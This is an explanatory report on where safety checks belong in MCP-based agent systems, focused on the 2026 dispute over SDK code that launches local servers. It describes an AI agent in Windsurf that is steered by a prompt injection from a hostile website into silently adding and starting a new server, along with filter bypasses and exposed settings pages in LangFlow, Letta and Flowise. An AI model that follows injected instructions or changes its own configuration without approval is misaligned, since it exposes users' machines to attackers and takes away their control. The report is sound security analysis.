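# Where Safety Checks for AI Agents Belong: In Shared Protocol SDKs or in Each Application

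## The parts of an agent system and where a check can run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request, in a fixed format, to do something such as read a file or send an email. The program around the model runs the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Engineers call such a request a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, as any request through which a model causes an outside system to read, write, compute or send something. Under this definition, looking up a customer's address and deleting it are both tool calls.

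A tool call passes through several pieces of software between the model's request and its effect, and different people wrote them. Any of these pieces could contain a check that stops the call. Developers disagree about which should, and in 2026 the disagreement became public over one widely used protocol.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages that AI applications exchange with outside tools and data sources. It lets developers connect an application to many tools without writing a separate integration for each. According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, they built it over the next few months, and the AI company Anthropic released it as open source that November.

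In December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new members, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of technical matters (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, seats belong to individuals, whoever employs them. Each official software development kit (SDK), a code library that developers build into their applications, has maintainers who decide for their own area. Core Maintainers can overrule them by majority vote, and the two Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any maintainer's decision. A fairly small group of named people therefore decides whether to put a check into the official SDKs.

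Their choices reach a lot of software. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count 5 billion SDK downloads up to November 2026, including more than 700 million in the latest 30 days, compared with a little over 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Other measures also show wide use, though each has gaps. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory for its assistant, Claude, listed over 950 MCP servers in July 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, but gives no absolute number for either month.

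### Who writes what

| Part | What it does | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including proposed tool calls | An AI laboratory |
| Host application | The agent product, such as a coding assistant; runs the loop around the model and decides what the agent may do | A product company, or an organisation building for itself |
| MCP client | Connector inside the host application, one per server | The host application's developers, often on top of an SDK |
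| SDK | Library that turns the protocol's rules into working code, for clients and for servers | The MCP project's SDK maintainers, or outside developers |
| MCP server | Offers tools and data to the client | The company behind the service, or anyone else |
| Gateway | Optional program through which an organisation routes its agents' tool calls to check and log them | A security vendor, or the organisation's own engineers |
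| Operating system | Runs local programs; a sandbox limits the files, networks and programs they can reach | The system's vendor; someone else usually sets the limits |
| Service | Finally acts: a code-hosting site, a database, a bank | The company that runs it |

The Model Context Protocol architecture page makes the host application responsible for enforcing security policies and handling user consent. The full conversation stays in the host application. Each server receives only the context it needs and can't see into other servers. This is good for privacy, but server developers have to write checks that can't use the conversation that led to a call.

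A server can run locally or remotely. The host application starts a local server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has. This is MCP's stdio transport. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

### One tool call, from proposal to effect

Suppose a developer tells a coding assistant to tidy up a code repository. The model looks through the branches (parallel lines of work kept in the same repository), finds one that nobody has changed for a year, and proposes to delete it. But the branch holds the only copy of a fix that a colleague still needs, and nothing in the model's input shows this. Software could stop the deletion at several places.

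1. *The connection.* Before the model can propose anything, the host application has to connect to a server that offers a branch-deleting tool. The client then requests the server's list of tools. The Model Context Protocol draft page on tools lets a server vary that list with the caller's permissions, so a caller with read-only access might never receive the deletion tool. The host application's developers can also hide it from the model.

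2. *The model.* A model may decline to delete the branch, or put a question to the developer first. The laboratory that trained it can make this more likely but cannot guarantee it, and hostile text in a file that the model reads can push it the other way.

3. *The host application.* The product company's code receives the proposal and applies its permission model, meaning its rules for which actions run freely, which need approval and which it refuses. This code has the developer's original instruction, the whole conversation and a screen on which to show an approval prompt. It may also have labels from the server that describe the tool as harmless or destructive, but the draft requires clients to treat those labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. A malicious server could label anything harmless.

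4. *The client and its SDK.* The client packs the tool's name and arguments into a message. Much of the code that runs here comes from the SDK's maintainers. It could reject a malformed call, or pass the call to a hook, a standard place where outside code can inspect, change or block a message. The SDK has the name of the branch. It does not have the conversation unless the host application's developers pass it along.

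5. *The gateway.* If the organisation uses one, its engineers can block the tool for everybody at once. The July 2026 release made this easier: as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained, each HTTP message now carries the method and the tool name in its headers, so a gateway can decide without opening the body. The branch name normally sits in the body. Under the draft text a server's author can copy chosen arguments into headers too; otherwise the gateway has to parse the message. A call to a local server over stdio has no HTTP headers at all.

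6. *The MCP server.* Its author can check the arguments and the caller's rights. The server can also hold the call and reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation, after which the client collects the answer and sends the call again. Supabase, a database company, intends to use this for queries that would delete data.

7. *The operating system.* If the server works on a local copy of the repository, deleting a branch means changing files on disk, and a sandbox can refuse the change. If the server forwards the request to a website, the sandbox can block the connection, but it has no way to tell a deletion from any other request on that connection.

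8. *The service.* The code-hosting site receives an ordinary request with the developer's credential attached. It can refuse if the credential does not carry the right to delete branches, or if the repository's owner has protected this one. Otherwise the branch is gone.

The service worked correctly at the last step, because the credential was valid and the developer had the right to delete branches. Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to a separation of roles. The person who made the request, the model that picked the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that carries it out may all be different parties. They connect this to the confused deputy problem in security, in which a go-between uses authority that the original requester may not have for that operation. A check close to the service covers every route to the branch, including a person typing the command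 by hand. A check nearer the user has more information about what the user wanted, but it covers only the calls that pass through that one product.

### Text, library, product

People who argue about "what MCP requires" often mean different things. The specification is a text, and an SDK is code written to follow it. An application may use all or part of an SDK, or its developers may have written their own client without one.

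Mistakes can enter at each handover. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) enhancement proposal on testing explains that SDK maintainers translate an English specification into code, and that tests sometimes reveal disagreements between two supposedly compliant SDKs. The MCP working group for SDKs coordinates this translation, but it does not own the specification text or cover SDKs from outside the project. Official SDKs can also differ in quality under MCP's tier rules, which require a 100% pass rate on conformance tests for the top tier, 80% for the middle tier and no minimum for the lowest. The maintainers of the PHP SDK, which is in the lowest tier, report in MCP's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* that it failed 38 of 39 scored login tests for clients in an August 2026 audit, a gap they had declared beforehand. Saying that something is "in the official SDK" can therefore mean quite different things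 in different programming languages.

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) uses three words in capitals, taken from internet standards, to show how binding its rules are. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks a free choice. The words carry these formal meanings only when they appear in capitals. The same revision, from November 2025, also says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case and so has only its ordinary English meaning. A few lines later, the specification states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The current draft still puts its consent principles in lower case.

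The formal rule on approval is weaker. Both the released July 2026 text from Model Context Protocol (2026) and the later draft say there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and both leave the form of interaction to the implementer. A product that deletes the branch without a prompt departs from a recommendation but breaks no formal requirement on this point. The pages are also unclear about which component should show the prompt. The tools page assigns it to "applications" in one place and to "clients" in another, while the architecture page makes the host application responsible for consent. Neither page gives the SDK any duty of its own.

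### Rules and the places that apply them

A policy is a rule, such as requiring a colleague's approval before anyone deletes a branch. An enforcement point is the place in the software where code compares an action with the rule and can stop it. Different people can write the policy and the enforcement point. In Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification, a separate policy engine supplies the decisions that fill the gateway's lists of allowed and denied tools, and the gateway must refuse a call whenever one of its own components fails. An SDK could separate rules from enforcement in a similar way, with its maintainers writing the enforcement point and each company supplying its own rules.

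A rule is only advice unless some part of the system enforces it. Through MCP's Roots feature, a client could specify the folders a server was supposed to stay within, but the protocol did not enforce that limit. The July 2026 release deprecated Roots, so it still works for now but new software should not adopt it. Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, explains that the proposal behind the change treated Roots as guidance, not access control. He suggests that developers check whether the host application, a gateway or a sandbox enforces their file policy.

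### The controls in dispute

The argument involves six kinds of control, which differ enough that they may not all belong in the same place.

The 2026 dispute centres on control over starting local programs. With the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a program on the user's machine, so whoever supplies the launch command chooses what runs there. The SDK commonly contains the launching code, but the application passes it the command, which may come from the user, a settings file or a less trustworthy source.

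Login tokens apply to remote servers. Park notes that MCP's login procedure covers HTTP connections and that a local server should get its credentials another way, such as from settings on the machine. Much of the login work is mechanical and identical in every product. Since July 2026, for example, a client must verify which login server issued a response before redeeming the login code inside, so that it doesn't send the code to the wrong party. But an agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a particular deletion. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a given action.

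Human approval requires a person and a way to reach them. A coding assistant can ask its user on screen, but an agent that runs overnight on a company server may have nobody watching. In either case, the SDK has no screen of its own.

The draft page on tools states that servers MUST validate all tool inputs, but checking arguments involves two different jobs. The first is to check an argument against the tool's published schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts, and confirm that the branch name is text and not a number. Any SDK can do that for any tool. The second is to decide whether this particular branch is safe to delete, which depends on the repository and the people who work in it, and no schema contains that information.

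Tools can also change after a user has approved them. When its list of tools changes, a server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one to every subscribed client. The notice goes through the SDK as an ordinary message, and the application's developers still have to decide whether to withdraw the earlier approval and prompt the user again.

Logging doesn't prevent any action, but without it nobody can work out afterwards who deleted the branch and on whose instruction. The draft recommends that clients log tool use for audit. The July release deprecated MCP's own logging messages, which let a server send log entries to a client. Park reads this as a move towards ordinary logging systems that can trace one user request through the model, the tools and the outside services.

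One view is that the shared SDK should enforce safety-critical checks by default, so that every product built on it inherits the protection. The other is that the SDK should carry messages faithfully and leave enforcement to each product's developers, who know its users, tasks and permission model.

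## The 2026 dispute over how MCP SDKs start local programs

On 15 April 2026, OX Security, which sells software-security tools, published a report on the code that MCP's official SDKs use to start local servers. OX called that code a critical vulnerability that every product built on the SDKs inherits. Anthropic had heard about the finding in January, replied that the code worked as intended, and declined to change it. The two companies agreed on what the code does but disagreed about who has to make it safe.

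### What the SDK does with a command

The investigation began in November 2025 with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. Its users could add a local MCP server by entering a command and its arguments. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* carries the account of OX's researchers, who found that the machine hosting GPT Researcher would run any operating-system command entered there, even one that didn't start an MCP server. GPT Researcher connects to MCP through an adapter library from LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework. The researchers first suspected that library, then traced the behaviour to the official SDK underneath it.

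To open a stdio connection, an application gives the SDK a program name and a list of arguments. The SDK starts the program through the operating system, then tries to open an MCP session with it. If the program responds correctly, the application has a working connection. Otherwise the application gets an error, but the program has already run and could have done anything the application's account is allowed to do.

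flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the maker of a rival gateway product, makes a lot of this order of events: the SDK executes first and validates afterwards. But no SDK could do it the other way round. It has nothing to talk to until the program is running, and a program's name doesn't reveal whether it speaks MCP. The SDK could only check the name and arguments against some rule beforehand, and most of OX's proposals are about what that rule should be.

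The security firm Cantina quotes the TypeScript SDK code that starts the program with the shell turned off. A shell is the interpreter that reads typed commands and gives special meaning to characters such as semicolons. With the shell off, an attacker can't use a semicolon in an argument to add a second command, which is the classic form of command injection. But the SDK starts whatever program its configuration specifies, so an application that lets outsiders influence the configuration lets them run programs on its machine.

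The technical part of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* compares two short pieces of code. In the first, a developer writes a fixed command that starts the developer's own server. In the second, the command is whatever a user typed. The call to the SDK is identical, and OX complains that nothing warns the developer about the second version. The field name "command" suggests that its contents will be run, but somebody building a settings page for adding servers may not think of it as a page for running programs.

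### How outsiders reached the command

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows in a browser, is the clearest case. Its settings page accepts stdio servers, and anyone who can reach the page can get a session token without logging in. OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow open to the public internet, although the tool was designed for local use. The researchers reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and say the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March. LangFlow's developers had let a page with no effective login start programs through the SDK, and the people who installed LangFlow put that page online.

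Letta, a platform for building agents with memory, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its servers still accepted stdio ones. OX Security altered a request on its way from the browser and ran a command on Letta's production machines. DocsGPT had the same flaw. According to OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, both companies have since fixed their hosted services.

Both sides of the argument need to explain the Flowise case. Flowise's developers knew that stdio was risky, so they allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from user input. One of the allowed programs was npx, which fetches and runs JavaScript packages but also has an option for running other commands. OX used that option to get past the filter in a single step. Upsonic, an agent framework with a similar list of approved programs, had the same weakness.

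Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs on the developer's machine and keeps its list of MCP servers in a configuration file that the agent can edit. In OX's demonstration, a developer visits a hostile website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf then fetches the site, the site serves it different text containing a hidden instruction. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as data steers what it does. The agent adds a new server to the file without showing the developer the change, and Windsurf starts the server at once. Windsurf never asks the developer to approve the edit or the launch.

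OX found that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot could also be led to edit their MCP configuration, but each required at least one click from the user. Their makers don't regard an edit that the user approved as a vulnerability. OX objects that the user may click without knowing what the edit does, which is a reasonable worry about any approval prompt. The prompts differed, and *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, OX Security's summary for security managers, credits Copilot with an explicit warning. OX's material is inconsistent about Cursor. The landing page for OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists both Cursor and Windsurf as needing no click, but according to the advisory, only Windsurf needed none.

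The researchers also tested how eleven online directories where developers find MCP servers review submissions. They submitted a harmless entry that a careful reviewer should have refused, and nine directories published it. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that GitHub rejected the entry and that Cline, the remaining directory, never responded. A different SDK design would not have changed these results.

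### What OX's numbers count

Within days, the trade press had repeated the figures in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. OX, a security vendor, produced the figures itself and announced in the same post that its platform now detects the problem.

| OX's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million downloads | Times that people or machines fetched the libraries concerned |
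| More than 7,000 public servers | Machines reachable from the internet that OX counts as exposed |
| Up to 200,000 instances | An upper estimate of vulnerable installations |
| More than ten CVEs | Entries in a public catalogue of security flaws (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) |
| Six live services | Commercial platforms on which OX succeeded in running a command |

The download figure is the weakest measure of risk. Many developers use the SDK only to write servers or only to connect to remote ones, and their software never starts a local program. Others start one fixed program that no outsider can change. The figure probably also counts some downloads twice. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a gateway to many AI models) and 22 million for FastMCP (a framework for MCP servers). Those add up to 152 million, which may well be where OX's total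 comes from. But LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python SDK, so installing either can also download the SDK.

The 7,000 figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. flyingpenguin gives the exact count as 7,374. A Shodan search can identify the software on a machine, but it normally can't show whether a stranger could reach the stdio settings. The larger estimate changed from a maximum to a minimum as it was repeated. OX's post gives "up to 200,000", while TechTalks gives more than 200,000 and OX's own summary for managers gives "200K+".

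The CVEs are better evidence because each one describes a flaw in a named product. OX's advisory lists twelve, all assigned to products rather than the SDK, as expected since the SDK's maintainers don't accept that it has a flaw. Their attribution has still caused confusion. *MCP Security*, in the documentation of a library called llmist, describes CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw across four official SDKs, whereas OX's advisory assigns that number to LiteLLM.

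The six live services are the smallest figure but the most persuasive evidence. OX ran a command on the production systems of companies with paying customers, which showed that the attack worked on them.

### The four proposed fixes

OX asked for four changes, three to the SDK and one to the directories. flyingpenguin reports that Anthropic declined all four.

Under **manifest-only execution**, the application's developers would describe every permitted server in a fixed file, and users could choose a server by name but not supply a command. This would have stopped the attacks on LangFlow, Letta and Flowise, but it would also have prevented LangFlow and Flowise users from connecting their own servers, which both applications deliberately allowed.

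A hosted service can probably do without that. It would be harder for a coding assistant, since its users install servers that its makers have never heard of, and somebody must be able to add them to the file. A manifest also helps only if the agent can't edit it. Windsurf's configuration file was already a list of servers and their commands, but the agent could write to it. The host application or the operating system, not the SDK, controls who may write to a file on the user's disk.

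**Command allowlisting** would make the SDK refuse to start any program that isn't on an approved list. OX presents Flowise as proof that filtering inside an application is too weak when the SDK underneath will run anything. flyingpenguin goes further and argues that the case refutes the idea that developers should be responsible, because Flowise's developers had done what Anthropic recommends.

The Flowise case shows that a careful team can get this wrong, but it is also a problem for OX's proposal. Flowise's filter failed because it approved programs by name, and one approved program could run others. The same list inside the SDK would have the same gap in every product that used it. Leaving npx and Python off the list would narrow the gap, but developers commonly use those programs to start local servers, and OX's example of correct use starts one with Python. An SDK list would stop the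 simplest attacks on products with no filter, such as GPT Researcher, until attackers learned to go through an approved program.

Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team at OX, told TechTalks that the protocol could block arbitrary commands by default and require developers who needed them to opt in by setting a flag whose name made the danger plain. This would have been most likely to help Letta and DocsGPT, which had stopped showing the stdio option to users while their servers still accepted it. If the SDK had refused stdio commands until someone turned them on, the forgotten option might not have worked.

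Requiring the flag would have helped less with Flowise and Windsurf. Both deliberately let users add local servers, so their developers would have set it, and Flowise's developers would have learned nothing new from it.

The flag is also hard to apply selectively. In the version that flyingpenguin describes, it applies only to configurations with "dynamic arguments", meaning values that aren't fixed in the code. But the SDK receives every command as text and has no way to distinguish one a developer wrote in the code from one a stranger typed at runtime. Requiring the flag for every stdio launch avoids that difficulty, but then every ordinary application sets it and it no longer singles out the dangerous ones. OX's sample code, for example, puts the warning flag on a fixed and harmless command.

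A tool that reads the source code before release can trace where a value comes from, and OX says its own product now does this. A flag would help such tools and human reviewers because they could search for it. This benefit takes only one extra line of code, which makes the opt-in the most practical of the three SDK changes.

With **signed marketplace manifests**, a directory would accept a server only if a developer whose identity it had verified signed a list of the files and network addresses the server needs. The nine directories would then at least have known who was submitting OX's test entry. But a signed program can still be harmful, and the listed limits have little effect unless a sandbox enforces them. This fix also wouldn't help with LangFlow, Letta, Flowise or Windsurf, where the command never came from a directory.

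OX's post overstates the benefit when it claims that manifest-only execution or an allowlist in the SDKs would "instantly" protect every downstream project. An allowlist would have failed as Flowise's did, and a manifest would not have helped Windsurf while the agent could edit the manifest. Existing products would also get no protection until they installed the new SDK version.

### Who replied to what

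Press accounts mix up two statements from Anthropic, the first of which was about the SDK. According to flyingpenguin, OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic answered that launching a command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

Anthropic's second statement, which rejected a report because the user has to give explicit permission for "the file change", was almost certainly about Claude Code, its coding assistant. ITPro prints the statement straight after its account of the SDK finding, as though it were the reply, but the SDK's launching code changes no file and doesn't prompt the user for permission. The statement fits the finding about coding assistants, where an agent edits a configuration file and the product asks the user to approve the edit. OX lists Claude Code among the products whose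 makers rejected that kind of report. As a defence of the SDK, the statement would be wrong, because nobody at LangFlow's end had to approve anything.

News reports also say that Anthropic told developers to sanitise their own inputs, meaning to check them and remove anything dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* quotes that line from OX, so the wording is OX's summary of Anthropic's position. LangChain's own reply, as flyingpenguin quotes it, left it to application developers "to validate and sanitize inputs from untrusted sources". FastMCP replied that stdio starts a program by design, as the MCP specification describes.

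TechTalks includes Microsoft among the companies that called the behaviour expected, and paraphrases the makers of code editors as arguing that users must decide whether they trust their workspace. Microsoft's reply was probably also about an editor, because OX's list of rejected reports includes Microsoft's GitHub Copilot among the coding assistants and no Microsoft product among the libraries. Cursor's makers similarly answered that the user must accept the edit. Google's Gemini-CLI team called the problem a known issue and planned no near-term fix.

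The library makers hold the application's developers responsible for where a command comes from, while the editor makers argue that the user approved the change. Neither defence covers Windsurf, where the developers let the agent write the command and the user was never asked to approve it.

### How strong the reply is

The library makers have a good argument, because the stdio feature is meant to run the configured command. Penligent, another security company, considers it too blunt to blame stdio for executing commands, since a client has to start a program to communicate with a local server.

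The SDK also lacks the information needed to tell a safe command from a dangerous one. A developer might write a command into the code, a user might choose it on their own laptop, or a stranger might send it to a public server, but the SDK would receive the same text in each case. The application's developers can find out whether the person has logged in, whether the machine is shared, and whether a model edited the configuration. A rule strict enough for the public server would get in the way of the laptop user.

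Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, makes the fullest version of this case in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. He accepts that OX's research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs. He objects to calling the SDK's design the flaw, because many developer tools run commands found in configuration files. Jupyter, the notebook program that data scientists use, has started its language engines from such a file since about 2015. The package manager npm runs a script named in a package's description when somebody installs the package.

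Hirschberg's best example is Git, which runs scripts called hooks from a particular folder at set moments. Nobody considers that a vulnerability. But in 2024 a crafted repository could write into that folder while a user was copying the repository, and this was considered a serious vulnerability. Hirschberg's test is therefore whether untrusted input can reach the place where commands run. By that test, LangFlow, Letta, Flowise and Windsurf each had a vulnerability, and the SDK did not.

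The weak point in his comparison is his medium rating for MCP's protection, which he bases on the user having to approve each server and restart the client. He is describing Claude Desktop and Cursor, which supply the approval step themselves. The SDK doesn't include one, so a developer who builds something like LangFlow on it would have to build their own.

His examples also don't show that this common pattern is safe. He himself reports that a worm called Shai-Hulud used those install scripts to spread through more than 795 npm packages in 2025, and that recent versions of pnpm, an alternative to npm, handle the scripts more strictly. So toolmakers can tighten a default like this after people abuse it.

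Hirschberg does think something has changed, because developers designed these configuration files assuming a person would look at them before the software acted on them, and a coding agent can now write one after reading a hostile web page. He recommends the approach of direnv, a tool that loads settings when a user enters a folder. direnv records a fingerprint of the approved file and asks for approval again if even one character changes. With this approach, Windsurf would have prompted the user before starting the new server. This fits that attack better than any of OX's three SDK proposals, although the product would still have to show the prompt and keep the agent away from the stored fingerprint.

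The library makers show that the application's developers are the ones who can tell a safe source from an unsafe one, but those developers have a poor record of doing so. OX made more than 30 disclosures, and its advisory lists five further flaws of the same kind that other researchers reported separately during 2025 and 2026. Unconnected developers kept making the same mistake with the same SDK feature, which is the usual argument for a safer default.

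### The security policy and later changes

The first official change was to documentation. flyingpenguin reports that after OX's initial report, Anthropic updated its security policy to recommend caution with MCP adapters, especially stdio ones. The code that launches local programs did not change. By then Anthropic had donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, so changing the SDKs was formally up to MCP's maintainers, even though OX addressed its demands to Anthropic.

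Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, sets out the project's position in more detail and describes which reports the maintainers will treat as security vulnerabilities. It says that with stdio, the client and server may run with the same privileges, and the SDK doesn't protect either from the other. A malicious server can already run arbitrary code because somebody has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server process it created.

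If a bug only lets one side crash or stall the other over stdio, the maintainers want an ordinary bug report. They still treat it as a security matter if an attacker can reach the same code over a remote connection or use the bug to escape a sandbox. According to the policy, the "SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", so anyone who runs stdio servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that separation themselves.

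This is sensible for what it covers, but it starts later than OX's complaint. The policy explains why the SDK won't mediate between two programs that are already running. OX's complaint is about the step before that, when someone other than the machine's owner may have chosen which program to start. The policy's reasoning still applies indirectly to that step. If starting a server gives it the full power of the account, then the choice of command is the decision that needs protecting, and the policy gives the SDK no part in it. According to Penligent's summary of MCP's separate best-practice advice, a client should show the user the exact command and get approval before starting a local server.

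The subject remains open within the Model Context Protocol project. The charter of its security group lists stdio process isolation as a topic to work on with the transports group, and security defaults across the SDKs as a topic to work on with the SDK maintainers, but listing these topics does not commit anyone to a change.

Fixes have come slowly, product by product. In August 2026, OX's table of ten cases listed three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) and one, Upsonic, as having added a warning. The other six, including Windsurf, were still marked "Reported". For Flowise, which isn't in the table, Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* lists version 3.1.0 as fixed, while OX's advisory lists versions above 3.1.0 as affected, which looks like a reversed inequality sign.

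Some developers have added their own restrictions in front of the SDK. llmist keeps a list of allowed commands. A contributor to mcpc, a command-line MCP client, proposed that when a user connects to every server in a configuration file at once, the client should skip the stdio entries, list what it skipped, and start those entries only if the user adds an explicit option. This is close to OX's third fix, except that the user sets the option and it applies only to bulk connections, where users are most likely to start a program without having looked at its entry.

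## The case for leaving enforcement to each application

The library makers who answered OX Security were defending one feature, launching local programs. In its documents, the MCP project applies the same reasoning much more widely, leaving most judgements about which actions an agent may take to the people who build products.

### What the MCP project leaves to implementers

Under the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, users must understand and consent to every data access and operation, and a host must get consent before it exposes user data to a server. But these "musts" are in lower case, and the specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce them. It recommends, with a capitalized SHOULD, that implementers build consent and authorization flows into their applications, add access controls, document the security implications, follow good security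 practice and consider privacy. A later draft keeps both the acknowledgment and the recommendations.

A protocol can't enforce consent because its messages don't show whether a person gave it. When a server holds a call until it gets a confirmation, the confirmation comes back as text. In an example from *Tools*, part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, the answer contains the word "accept". The server receives the same text whether a person read the question and clicked a button or a line of code filled in the word.

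The specification also requires more of servers than of clients. Servers MUST validate inputs, implement "proper access controls", limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It only recommends, with SHOULD, that clients ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a call's inputs before sending it, so that they can catch data leaks. Some enforcement is therefore compulsory, but whoever writes the server has to implement it and decide what "proper" means.

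The project's interest groups, which gather problems and make recommendations, set similar limits on their scope. The charter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Authorization Interest Group excludes how a product logs in its own users, calling this "a host concern, not a protocol concern". The Security Interest Group excludes step-by-step guides to hardening particular products. A third group works on the labels that servers give their tools, which MCP calls annotations, and its charter still lists how those labels should interact with human approval as an open question.

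Under this position, SDK maintainers are still responsible for defects in their code, while product developers decide which correctly delivered calls their agent should make. None of these documents exempts SDKs from security duties, and the Model Context Protocol's security policy treats login bypasses, token leaks, injection bugs and cross-tenant access (one customer reaching another's data) as vulnerabilities when a flaw in the specification or an official SDK causes them.

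*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, recounts how the project arrived at this approach when it discussed annotations, the labels that servers attach to their tools. Spahr-Summers, the protocol's co-creator, asked how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it, based on the information it has about the server. For example, a company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, but someone who has installed a stranger's server does not.

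The July 2026 release left more decisions to each application. MCP no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, returns an identifier that the model passes back in later calls. An SDK can't distinguish this identifier from any other string. The server should check on every call that the caller has a right to that cart, according to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, but this guidance isn't binding.

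Akamai, a cloud and security company, warned before the release that it left critical security boundaries "entirely up to the developers". The trade publication SecurityWeek reported the warning and listed cross-tenant access among the likely flaws. Akamai's description is fair for the shopping cart, but "entirely" is too strong for the release as a whole, which requires clients and servers to make several login checks.

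### The argument step by step

These documents mostly state conclusions. The argument behind them runs roughly as follows.

1. Whether an agent should take an action depends on who asked for it, what the task is, where the action takes effect and whether anyone can reverse it.
2. The application's developers know these things, or can build the product to find them out. The SDK receives a tool name and some arguments.
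3. A fixed rule in the SDK therefore gives the same answer to calls that differ in the ways that matter.
4. Such a rule will block some legitimate actions or let some harmful ones through, and often both.
5. The decision should therefore sit in the application.

Whether an agent's action is acceptable depends on the circumstances. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the same report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another party, and permission for one method need not cover the other. Circumstances can also change during the task. If the recipient's contact details change while the finished report is queued, the earlier approval may no longer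 hold.

The application's developers may not know everything relevant, especially whether an action can be reversed. Recovering a deleted file, for example, depends on whether the storage service keeps old versions, and the server's author may know more about that than they do. They can't learn how long backups last from a label that marks a tool as destructive.

Application developers are better placed to determine who may do what. A company normally keeps that information in its own identity system, and the Agentic AI Foundation expects many companies to connect MCP's login rules to the systems they already run. An in-house application can look up an employee's role in that system, but an SDK maintainer writing one library for every company can't know what the roles are.

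### One delete call in three products

Suppose three products use the same SDK, and in each one an agent calls a server's delete_file tool with the argument exports/march.csv. Suppose also that the maintainers have built the SDK to always ask a human before a deletion.

The rule works in a coding assistant. A developer who has asked the assistant to clean up old files is at the screen when the prompt appears. The prompt shows the file's name, and the developer remembers that the file holds the only copy of March's figures and clicks no.

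Asking for confirmation in the SDK works less well when a clean-up covers forty files. The SDK receives forty separate calls and triggers forty prompts, and by the tenth the developer is probably clicking without reading. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. The application's code has the context to group the forty calls into one task, so it can show the developer the whole list once.

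The rule can stall an unattended job. Suppose a company runs an agent every night in a disposable container, an isolated environment that it creates for one task and then discards. The agent downloads some data, writes a report and tries to delete its working copy, which would disappear with the container anyway. Nobody is there to answer the prompt, so the call waits until the job times out and the report never arrives.

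The company's engineers will probably write a few lines of code that answer yes to every confirmation prompt. That code will keep answering yes even if somebody later connects the container to a shared disk. The engineers would do better to control what the container can reach. According to the Model Context Protocol post on annotations, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

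In customer service, the rule gives the decision to the wrong person. One agent acts for thousands of customers through a single company account. Suppose a customer asks it to delete exports/march.csv. An approval prompt appears in the chat window, and the customer clicks yes because they just asked for the deletion. But the file is a billing record that covers several customers, and the company has to keep it. An employee should have decided, or the application should have refused outright.

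Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user from the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, because a user may request something that the operator's policy prohibits. Zhou and Zhang likewise define approval as confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer. An instruction to "ask a human" doesn't specify which of them should approve, and the SDK can't determine this because the protocol doesn't cover end-user login. The SDK may not even have the customer's identity, let alone a list of their files. Surapani and colleagues consider even a company-wide "support assistant" role too coarse, and want permissions to vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the support ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

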